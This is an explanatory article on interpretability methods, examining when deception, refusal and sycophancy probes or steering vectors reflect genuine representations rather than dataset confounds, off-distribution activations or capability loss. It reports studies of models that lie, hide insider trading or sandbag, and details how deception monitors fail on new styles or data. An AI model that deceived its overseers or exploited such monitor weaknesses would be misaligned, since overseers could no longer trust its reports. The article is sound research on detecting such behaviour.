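# How to tell a genuine probing or steering result from distribution shift, capability loss, attention sinks and forgetting

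## What probing and steering results claim

Probing and steering are techniques for studying what happens inside a large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude. In probing, researchers record the numbers the model computes while processing a text, and train a simple classifier to predict some property of the text from them. In steering, they change those numbers while the model runs and observe the effect on its output. AI safety researchers use both to study behaviour that outputs alone may not reveal, such as deception, or that they want to control, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the refusal of harmful requests. A reliable deception probe could serve as a monitor, and a reliable way to suppress deception could serve as a safeguard. Both uses require researchers to have found deception itself inside the model, rather than something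 that merely accompanies it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It first converts each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A layer does not replace a token's vector but adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call its value for one token at one layer an activation. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

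h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights sum to one, and the head uses them to average information from those positions. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since every layer works on the sum of what came before, a change to the residual stream at one layer can affect everything after it.

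### How researchers train and score a probe

To build a linear probe for deception, researchers collect texts labelled deceptive or honest, run them through the model and save the activations h at a chosen layer. They then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. Another function can convert the score into a probability. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far each activation extends along it.

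The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), computed on examples not used in training. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. The team's post on the work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, but the team still judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

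AUROC measures how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch most cases at a tolerable false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents that use software tools, a probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when its threshold was set to falsely flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to falsely flag 1%.

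### Steering vectors and ablation

The simplest way to obtain a steering vector is to subtract one average from another:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for activations on examples that show the behaviour and h⁻ for activations on examples that do not. During a run, the researchers replace each activation h at the chosen layer with h' = h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α steers the model away from the behaviour. The same α can be a small change in one model and a large one in another, because the typical size of the residual stream varies with depth and architecture. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also expresses the strength relative to that size.

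Contrastive activation addition (CAA) applies this recipe to matched pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made two copies of each two-option question, ending one with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They averaged the activation differences at the letter, then added the result at every position after the user's prompt. On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people correct or change it), Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the average probability started at 0.63 and fell slightly in both directions, to 0.60 and 0.56.

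Ablation removes something from the computation to see what changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, list the usual substitutes for the removed part: zero, its average value, or its value on a different input. To ablate a single direction v, researchers subtract from each activation whatever part of it lies along v:

h' = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction and leaves the rest unchanged. It therefore removes more when that component is larger, whereas contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the same vector everywhere. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of CAA, because the vector added doesn't depend on how much of the behaviour the model already shows.

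### Decodable, used, specific

The sentence "this model has a deception direction" can mean three different things. The first is that deception is decodable from the model's activations. The second is that the model uses this information when it produces its answer. The third is that the direction represents deception specifically, rather than something broader or merely related.

A probe's high score on held-out data is evidence that some information can be decoded from the representation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that the score doesn't show how much that information shapes the representation. The training data also limits which property we can say the probe decodes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers a "truth" probe fit only on situations where the model should answer truthfully. In every training example, the true answer is also the one the task prescribes, so the probe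 may have learned either.

High scores can also be easy to achieve. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The experimenters built a direction from simple contrast pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. This direction identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. They attributed this to activations with and without the trigger being so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

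Researchers have to intervene to show that the model uses the information, because a model can carry information without using it in its answer. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activations and measures the effect on the model's main task. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer on trials where the model had just given a wrong one, with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance rate.

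Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the components a truth probe relies on also influence the model's answers. They studied a probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many separate components. They ranked the components by alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. Only about 12% of the top components appeared in both rankings. Ablating these shared components flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many the team removed. Ablating components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Most of the components the probe relied on most heavily therefore had little influence on the answer.

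Across many concepts, too, a direction's AUROC is a poor guide to whether it will steer the model. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on sets of 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Linear probes and difference-in-means vectors detected the concepts about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942. When used for steering, the probe directions scored 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2 and the difference-in-means vectors scored 0.239, while prompting the model scored 0.894.

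Activations can also affect a model's output even when probes decode little from them. In a vision model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found positions in the middle layers where swapping activations changed the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count there. If ablating information doesn't change the output, that is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route.

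Testing specificity requires measuring behaviours other than the named one. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If ablating a direction moves deception by 25 points and three control behaviours by 5 points each, specificity is 25/40, or about 0.63. If it moves all four by 25 points, specificity is 0.25. *VIAS* (2026), which steers models towards an organisation's values, notes that different values can produce similar steering vectors, which is a reason to expect steering to affect more than the named behaviour.

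Showing that a model uses a component does not establish what the component represents. Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 shared components in a model instructed to answer deceptively. On 800 statements, the ablation changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy did not rise. They interpret this as the loss of evidence in favour of "True", but ablating a component that merely favoured the word "True" could produce the same imbalance.

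A direction is a genuine representation of deception when deception is decodable along it, the model uses it, and its effects are specific to deception. This is somewhat stricter than Barez and colleagues' definition of a "feature", which requires a structure in the activations to predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. They treat specificity as a separate test of causal validity. Neither definition requires the direction to be unique. For example, a model may represent refusal in several layers and in several forms, and a researcher may have found only one of them.

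### Rival explanations

A high probe score or a successful intervention can have other causes:

- Dataset quirks: the deceptive and honest examples also differ in something else, such as length, topic or format, and the direction captures that difference.
- Activations outside their normal range: the intervention produces vectors unlike any that the later layers received in training, and the output changes for that reason.
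- Capability loss: the intervention damages the model's general abilities, and the measured behaviour falls with them.
- Attention sinks: a few tokens, often including the first, draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning and can carry enormous activation values, which distort averages and directions.
- Forgetting: fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, has overwritten or hidden something the model could do before, and researchers mistake the result for the behaviour they are studying.

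An invented example shows how each could produce the same result. Researchers have a chat assistant play a salesperson and give it 100 prompts in which a customer asks about a product fault that the underlying model learned about in training. A second language model grades the answers and marks 80 of them as deceptive. The researchers compute a "deception direction" from a separate set of deceptive and honest texts, ablate it, and run the same prompts again. The grader now marks 55 answers as deceptive.

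If the direction is a genuine representation, 25 lies became honest answers because the model lost information it was using to deceive. The 55 remaining lies are consistent with this, since other parts of the model may carry the same information.

Now suppose that all the deceptive texts came from role-play prompts and all the honest ones from plain questions, a flaw that *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a study of small models, acknowledges in one of its own experiments. The direction would then represent playing a character. Ablating it would make the assistant drop the salesperson's role in 25 conversations and state the facts. Deception would fall, but the ablation would also stop the assistant from playing harmless characters, such as a pirate.

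The direction might be unrelated to deception or role-play. Subtracting it could leave the later layers with activations they cannot process normally, so the assistant offers a stock apology or changes the subject in 25 conversations. The grader would find no false statement in those answers and mark them as not deceptive. A change of similar size in a random direction, the kind of control that *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses, might have had the same effect.

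Deceiving a customer also takes some ability. The assistant has to recall the fault, remember that it is trying to make the sale, and invent a plausible, consistent story. A damaged model fails at this, and 25 of its lies become too muddled for the grader to classify as lies. If the researchers had used two-option questions, damage would have pulled the score towards the 50% expected from guessing, and 55% is close to that.

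An attention sink could have affected the averages the researchers computed. Suppose they averaged over all the tokens in each text, and in one dimension the first token always has a value of 1,000 while other tokens have values near 1. The first token contributes 50 to the average for that dimension in deceptive texts of 20 tokens, but 25 in honest texts of 40 tokens. That gap of 25 is much larger than the differences in every other dimension, so the "deception direction" points almost entirely along this one. Ablating it removes the first token's large value, which may change how later layers distribute attention over the whole conversation and make the 25 lies disappear as a side effect.

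Forgetting would also cast doubt on the 80%. Suppose fine-tuning on the company's sales scripts had left the assistant unable to retrieve what it had learned about the fault, so that 25 of the 80 false answers were errors rather than lies. If the direction mostly reflects the change that fine-tuning made to the activations, ablating it restores the assistant's access to that information, and the 25 errors become correct answers. The grader then records less deception, although the assistant lies as often as before.

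These causes can also combine. The score would still be 55% if ten of the 25 answers were muddled, eight came from the dropped role, and only seven came from the loss of a genuine representation of deception.

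## Probes that read the dataset instead of the behaviour

Texts that show a behaviour nearly always differ in other ways from texts that do not, such as in length, topic or prompt template. This kind of difference is a confound if it correlates with the label strongly enough to predict it. On data where that correlation holds, a probe that reads the confound scores as well as one that reads the behaviour.

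### Why activations make confounds easy to find

A straight line can separate any three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, unless the points lie in a row. Similarly, a flat boundary in d dimensions can separate d + 1 points under any labelling, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. Google's largest Gemma 3 model has activations with 5,376 dimensions, so a linear probe on it could fit 1,200 training examples perfectly even if their labels were random.

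A probe that has only memorised random labels scores at chance on held-out examples, but one that has found a real difference unrelated to the behaviour can still score well. Activations carry a lot of information unrelated to the behaviour, because a model needs it to predict the next token. To continue a pirate's speech, for instance, it has to track that a pirate is speaking. Researchers also usually penalise large weights when they fit a probe. This favours features that shift the activations a lot, because the probe can detect them with small weights. A prompt template may well shift the activations more than a subtle sign of deception does.

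*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Training data, layer choice and the method of combining tokens mattered much less. The same problem affects probes for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested).

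### A worked example

Suppose half the answers in a dataset are deceptive. Most of the deceptive answers are formal and most of the honest ones are casual, so that style and label agree in 95% of cases. The activations also contain a genuine sign of deception, which is right 80% of the time. For simplicity, the two cues' errors are independent.

Write s = +1 for formal and −1 for casual, and b = +1 or −1 for the sign of deception. The best way to combine the cues is to weight each by its log-odds, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for style and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the sign of deception:

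score = 2.94s + 1.39b

Whenever the cues disagree, the probe's output matches the style. The researchers then apply the probe to new data in which style and label agree in only 50% of cases, so style does not predict deception.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy, same source | AUROC, same source | Accuracy, new data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 95% | 0.95 | 50% | 0.50 |
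| Sign of deception only | 80% | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Both, weighted as above | 95% | 0.98 | 50% | 0.65 |

The probe with the best score on the original source does worse on the new data than one that ignores style. Ordinary held-out data cannot show this, because after a random split, style matches the label in 95% of answers in both the training and held-out portions. Out of 1,000 held-out answers, about 50 have the "wrong" style for their label. The combined probe gets all of these wrong and still has 95% accuracy. Scoring those 50 separately would reveal the problem, but the researchers would first have to suspect style and record it.

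### Deception probes on Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) looked for this kind of failure in Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt that asked for honest answers and once with a prompt that asked for deliberately false ones. Kumar recorded the activation at the last token of each answer and trained linear probes on 60% of the data. The best probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size.

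Kumar then added a style instruction, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate", to both system prompts and generated 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight styles. Kumar did not train the probes further.

| Model | AUROC, original style | Mean AUROC, eight new styles | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.499, 0.820 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.542, 0.865 |
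| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.566, 0.672 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.429, 0.544 |

One of four hypotheses Kumar set out before collecting the data was that a single direction encodes every kind of deception. If so, a probe trained on one kind should reach an AUROC of 0.90 on the others. Kumar tested this on role-play scenarios and on answers that contradicted what the model otherwise appeared to believe, and the prediction failed at all four model sizes. At 27B, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on contradicted beliefs. The 0.147 score means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the new dataset did not help on average.

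Kumar also cites the low scores of probes limited to one dimension, 0.609 to 0.804, as evidence against this hypothesis. That evidence is weak because the single dimension was the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, and deception need not lie along it. The full linear probe also uses one direction, its weight vector w, and it scored 0.998 or more. One direction was therefore enough within each dataset, though the failed transfer shows that no single direction worked for all three.

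Another hypothesis was that deception occupies a subspace, a set of several directions used together. Probes on the first five principal components reached 0.908 to 0.990, which Kumar takes as weak support. Kumar also looked for components of the honest-to-deceptive differences that stood out from a comparison in which the signs of differences were reversed at random, and found none. If this reversed whole vectors, the null result was almost inevitable, because reversing a vector doesn't change how far it extends along any axis. The third hypothesis was a cone, in which deceptive activations fan out on one side only. Kumar could not test it without an identifiable subspace.

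The last hypothesis, that the probes measure entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token), clearly failed. Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the absolute correlation between probe score and entropy never exceeded 0.454, and removing entropy from the activations lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

Kumar attributes the collapse to narrow training data. To test this, Kumar retrained the 4B and 27B probes on the original answers plus pirate, formal, robotic and poetic ones, then evaluated them on four styles absent from the training data (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic). The mean AUROC was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. Kumar concludes that the largest model's poor result was entirely an artefact of the training distribution.

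The 27B figures don't support such a strong conclusion, because the layer changed as well. The probe that collapsed to 0.485 read layer 27, and the retrained one read layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained only on the original answers scored 0.921 on the four unfamiliar styles, and varied training raised this to 0.983. Most of the recovery therefore came with the new layer. The original data couldn't have shown which layer to choose, since probes at every layer past the first 30% scored above 0.996 on it.

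The recovery shows that the activations contain information that separates the two conditions even in unfamiliar styles, but it doesn't show that this information concerns deception. In every style, the deceptive answers followed an instruction to give a false answer, and the honest ones followed an instruction to be honest. Varying the style removed the correlation between style and label, but the instruction still correlated with the label.

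Kumar has evidence that the probes respond to the instruction to deceive. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, depending on the model, the answer still contained the correct fact. The original probes gave these failed lies almost the same scores as successful ones (0.999 and 0.998 at 4B, 0.998 and 1.000 at 27B). The sorting used crude string matching, which counted "World War II" as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII". Even so, a probe that depended on whether the answer was false should have scored the two groups at least somewhat differently. Kumar accepts that the probes may detect either an intention to deceive or merely a deceptive prompt, and favours the latter. Separating the two would take a dataset in which the model deceives without being told to.

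### Transfer between deception datasets on Llama

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a probe that transfers badly could have transferred well with the same training data. They trained on a single dataset of role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an opportunity to lie. The dataset contained 172 deceptive and 59 honest answers after they removed ambiguous cases. They tested on three other datasets. In two of them the model plays a trader: in one it reports on its trades and may conceal that it used insider information, and in the other it has to confirm that it used none. The third covers sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks.

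A probe trained on the full role-play activations scored 0.706 on the trading report, 0.874 on the confirmation and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then reduced the activations to the first 100 principal components of the role-play data. Probes trained directly on each target using only those components scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The components therefore contained enough information to separate the classes in all three targets, but the role-play probe had combined them badly.

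Next they searched for a better subset of components. Starting with none, they added whichever component most improved the score on the target, refitted the probe on role-play data, and repeated until the gain fell below 0.001. The search stopped after an average of 15 components for the report, 8 for the confirmation and 14 for sandbagging. With these components, the role-play probe scored 0.929 on the report and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on the targets.

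These scores are upper bounds on transfer. The weights came only from role-play data, but Yoo and Skapars chose the components using labelled examples from the target dataset, which would not be available when monitoring for a new kind of deception. They scored each subset of components on examples left out of the search, which guards against overfitting to individual answers but not against a quirk shared by the whole target dataset.

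Keeping only the components that the original role-play probe weighted most heavily gave about the same transfer as keeping all of them. Keeping those that a probe trained on the target dataset weighted most heavily worked well for the trading report but took performance on sandbagging below chance. A component can separate the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions, and then the weights learned on role-play make the result worse.

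### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also do well because it is flexible enough to learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a measure of this, called selectivity, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they randomly gave each distinct word one of the same 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word occurred. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

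A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task with arbitrary labels. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on parts of speech are weak evidence about ELMo, because it also memorised the arbitrary labels well. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first.

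High selectivity is evidence against memorisation, but later work disputes what low selectivity means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, so the best model for that task is one that only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), other tests ranked one method as the least able to learn a task by itself. That method scored 74.48% on the control task, so it looked the least selective. The paper suggests that the model's representations may already contain what the control task requires. They do contain word identity, which determines the control label.

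For deception probes, the more serious limitation is that a probe relying on a confound still passes the test. In the worked example, a probe trained on random labels would score about 0.5 on held-out answers, so the combined probe, which scores 0.98, would have a selectivity of 0.48 even though it relies mainly on style.

A better control preserves the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into the model. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which kept the link between position and success. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by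 an average of 0.284 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

In the worked example, the equivalent control would shuffle the labels separately within the formal and casual answers. Style would still agree with the shuffled label 95% of the time, so the control probe would score about 0.95. Selectivity would drop from 0.48 to 0.03, which is a much fairer measure of what the probe detects beyond style. This control only works for confounds that the researchers have identified.

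### Baselines that receive only the text

A simple classifier trained on the text alone, without activations, shows how much accuracy surface features can give. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran this check on probes that detect harmful requests. On held-out data from the training source, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% on most combinations of datasets. The probes' high accuracy is therefore no evidence that they detect anything deeper than words and phrases, although the comparison doesn't prove that they rely on them.

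The same check can also support a probe's result. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a word-frequency classifier on the same synthetic conversations as its probes, and the classifier did significantly worse than the best probe on the evaluation datasets. Word frequencies alone are therefore unlikely to explain the probe's success, though word order, tone and other features the classifier ignores could still contribute.

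The text given to the baseline also matters. Kumar reports how far each probe beat a text-only classifier, and subtracting those margins from the probes' scores puts the classifier's AUROC between 0.478 and 0.557, close to chance. The classifier must have received only the answers, because the system prompts would have given away every label. The model, however, had processed the system prompt before it reached the last token of the answer, so the activation could carry that information. A baseline given the same text as the model would have scored 1, and no probe could have beaten it. The near-chance result is also some evidence against the view that the original probes relied on the style of the answers, because the classifier should have scored higher if the answers had differed much in vocabulary.

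### Probes on untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. Researchers copy the network's architecture, fill it with random weights, and train the same probe on the copy's activations. The copy has learned nothing, so a probe that succeeds on it must be using information already present in the input.

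The proposed test repeats this for B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks whose probes do at least as well) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks can be enough for this check, because the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048. The experiments used 100 random networks. In one, linear probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random versions of BERT. In another, probes predicted parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random versions. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The vectors for the names explained about 45% of the variation before entering any layer. Passing them through random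 layers reduced this to about 38%, while probes on the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on random layers.

A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. The film-review result means only that BERT's layers added nothing detectable to what a probe can recover from a scrambled mixture of the words. Passing the test shows that training added something to the layer, but not necessarily the named behaviour. Training also teaches a model to represent style, topic and role-play, so a deception probe that detects any of these could far outperform one fitted to the untrained model. The test checks whether the probe merely recovers the input, but it doesn't rule out most dataset confounds.

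### Matched pairs

Researchers can remove a confound by building pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour. Wang and colleagues started with harmful prompts and had a language model rewrite them with harmless words in the same grammatical structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had been at least 98.6% accurate on the original data correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When the team paraphrased some of the harmless prompts to change their structure, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes also reacted to individual words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

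Deception is harder to isolate because a model usually needs a reason to deceive, and that reason also makes the deceptive texts differ from the honest ones. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, therefore tested the published probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on falsehoods told without intent to mislead: sarcastic answers, a "wrong answers only" game, characters such as a medieval peasant who could not know better, and requests to recite or translate someone else's deceptive line. The probes often produced high false-positive rates. A falsehood probe could correctly respond to some of these cases, but none of them involves deceptive intent. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tested eight earlier probes on personas that assert false things, identifies the make-up of the training data as the biggest difference between the probes. Developers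 presented some of them as deception probes but had in effect trained them on examples of lies.

Matching also helps when the suspected confound is simple to measure. Nyoma studied a statistic based on the rank of a prompt's activations, roughly how many independent directions they occupy. It was higher for prompts that told a model to lie, but those prompts were also longer, and length by itself raises the statistic. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens until the lengths matched. On 20 geographical facts, the honest average rose from 0.160 to 0.179, against 0.238 for lies, and the AUROC stayed at 1.000. Length therefore accounted for about a quarter of the original gap, at least when it came as filler. Nyoma attributes the rest to deception, but the lie prompts also contained role-play instructions, which padding does nothing to match. (Length can also distort averages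 through the very large values at the first token, which padding may change as well.)

### Tests on a new distribution

Testing a probe on data from another source can reveal a confound that researchers haven't identified, because a probe that relied on it will fail if the new data lacks it. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, then tested them on collections from elsewhere. Across seven models from 4 to 72 billion parameters, the probes recognised 0% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench, two standard test sets. They still classified 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless prompts correctly. Performance fell sharply for probes on early, middle and late layers, and for probes on models without instruction training.

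These accuracies are measured at a fixed threshold, which makes the failure hard to diagnose. A probe that classifies every HarmBench prompt as harmless may no longer separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, or it may still score HarmBench prompts higher, with all the scores shifted below the old threshold. An AUROC computed on HarmBench and unfamiliar harmless prompts together would distinguish these cases. The first would undermine the claim that the probe reads harmfulness, while the second would only require recalibrating the threshold.

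A good score on new data rules out only the confounds that the new data lack, so a confound that both datasets share, such as an explicit instruction to lie, could still explain the result. A poor score has several possible causes. The new data may contain a different behaviour under the same name. For example, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that choosing the best single probe improved average AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. The model may also have changed since the probe was trained, as when researchers apply a probe to a fine-tuned version.

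### A poor probe or an absent representation

When a probe fails on new data, the model may still have a general representation of the behaviour that the probe missed. In the worked example, the activations contained a sign of deception that was right 80% of the time in both datasets, but training put more weight on style because style was the better predictor in the training data.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. They asked three of their models whether prompts were safe, and the models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly in every dataset, including the two on which the probes had failed. The models could evidently tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But asking a model whether a request is safe leads it to work out the answer. It may not compute the same judgement when it merely reads the request, and even if it does, the judgement may not lie along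 a direction that a linear probe could find.

The Llama study comes closer, since its target-trained probes used activations from the same layer as the failed ones. But a probe trained on the trading data can rely on quirks of that data, just as the original probe could rely on quirks of role-play. If we blame the probe whenever it fails on new data, and treat success after retraining as proof of a representation, no result could show that the representation is absent. Supporting the reply therefore requires a probe that transfers to the new data without being trained on it.

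Yoo and Skapars tried to select useful components without target data. They gave a language model the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each of the 100 components, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. They kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs and trained a probe on those alone. Its AUROC on the trading report rose from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the search that used target labels. On sandbagging it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap.

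For the trading report, the role-play data did contain a more general signal that the original probe had missed, but it is less certain what that signal represents. According to the language model's descriptions, several of the selected components contrast denying or deflecting with admitting or giving details. People often deceive by denying or deflecting, but innocent people also answer accusations that way. Another component, which the label-guided search had picked for both the trading report and sandbagging, mainly distinguished vocabulary about medical leave from vocabulary about project updates. Yoo and Skapars did not ablate any of the components, so their study does not show whether the model uses them when it deceives.

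## Steering that pushes activations outside their normal range

Steering can cause a second kind of distribution shift, in which the intervention itself creates the unfamiliar data, rather than researchers applying a probe to a new source. During training, a model's later layers received only activations that its earlier layers had produced. When steering pushes activations outside that range, the later layers still compute an output. It may be the output the researchers wanted, but it may reveal little about how the model normally works.

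### The relative size of a push

A simple measure of how far steering moves an activation is

η = ‖αv‖ / typical ‖h‖

The relative steering strength, η, is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at the same layer. Suppose the residual stream typically has length 100 and the steering vector has length 5. If researchers multiply the steering vector by α = 8, the added vector has length 40 and η is 0.4. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, the activation's length becomes √(100² + 40²), or about 108, and its direction turns by about 22 degrees. With α = 80, η is 4, the new length is about 412, and the activation turns by about 76 degrees.

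The change in the activation's direction matters more than the change in its length, because each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. After rescaling, the original activation, which carries what the model had computed about the prompt, keeps 93% of its size when η is 0.4 but only 24% when η is 4.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that as α grows, the next-token probabilities eventually depend only on v and not on the prompt. This happens because later layers rescale their inputs, so they can add only a bounded amount to the residual stream, while αv grows without limit. In experiments on eleven models, the most likely next tokens at α = 200 included "happiness" and "laughter" for a joy vector, "terror" and "murderous" for an evil vector, and "thieves" and "truth" for a lying vector. A grader looking for signs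 of joy could count "happiness" as a success, even if the vector had only been converted into a related word. The lying vector's tokens are even weaker evidence of the intended behavior, because a model can produce words about dishonesty without lying.

Steering can push an activation outside its normal range even when η is small, because activations at one layer can share a large component and differ only slightly from one another. Suppose switching a prompt from its honest to its deceptive version normally moves the activation by 2. A push of 40 is then 20 times the natural change, even though η is only 0.4.

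By this second measure, contrastive activation addition (CAA) with α = 1 looks modest, since the average of several difference vectors can't be longer than their average length. But CAA usually takes the differences at the answer letter and adds their average at every position after the prompt. A change that is normal at the answer letter may never occur naturally at other tokens.

### Steering vectors in a sparse autoencoder

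An early result about steering vectors and the normal range of activations involved sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation into components called features. Each feature is a learned direction with a weight of zero or more. Researchers had hoped to find out what a steering vector does by running it through a sparse autoencoder.

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows that a sparse autoencoder can give a misleading interpretation of a steering vector that is much shorter than the model's ordinary activations. The paper's example is a CAA vector for corrigibility in Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder adds a fixed constant when it computes each feature's weight, and because the vector was so short, its interpretation mostly reflected these constants. When Mayne et al. ran a vector of zeros through the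 autoencoder, four of the five strongest features were the same as the steering vector's, and the strongest had a weight of 89.06, compared with 95.04 for the steering vector.

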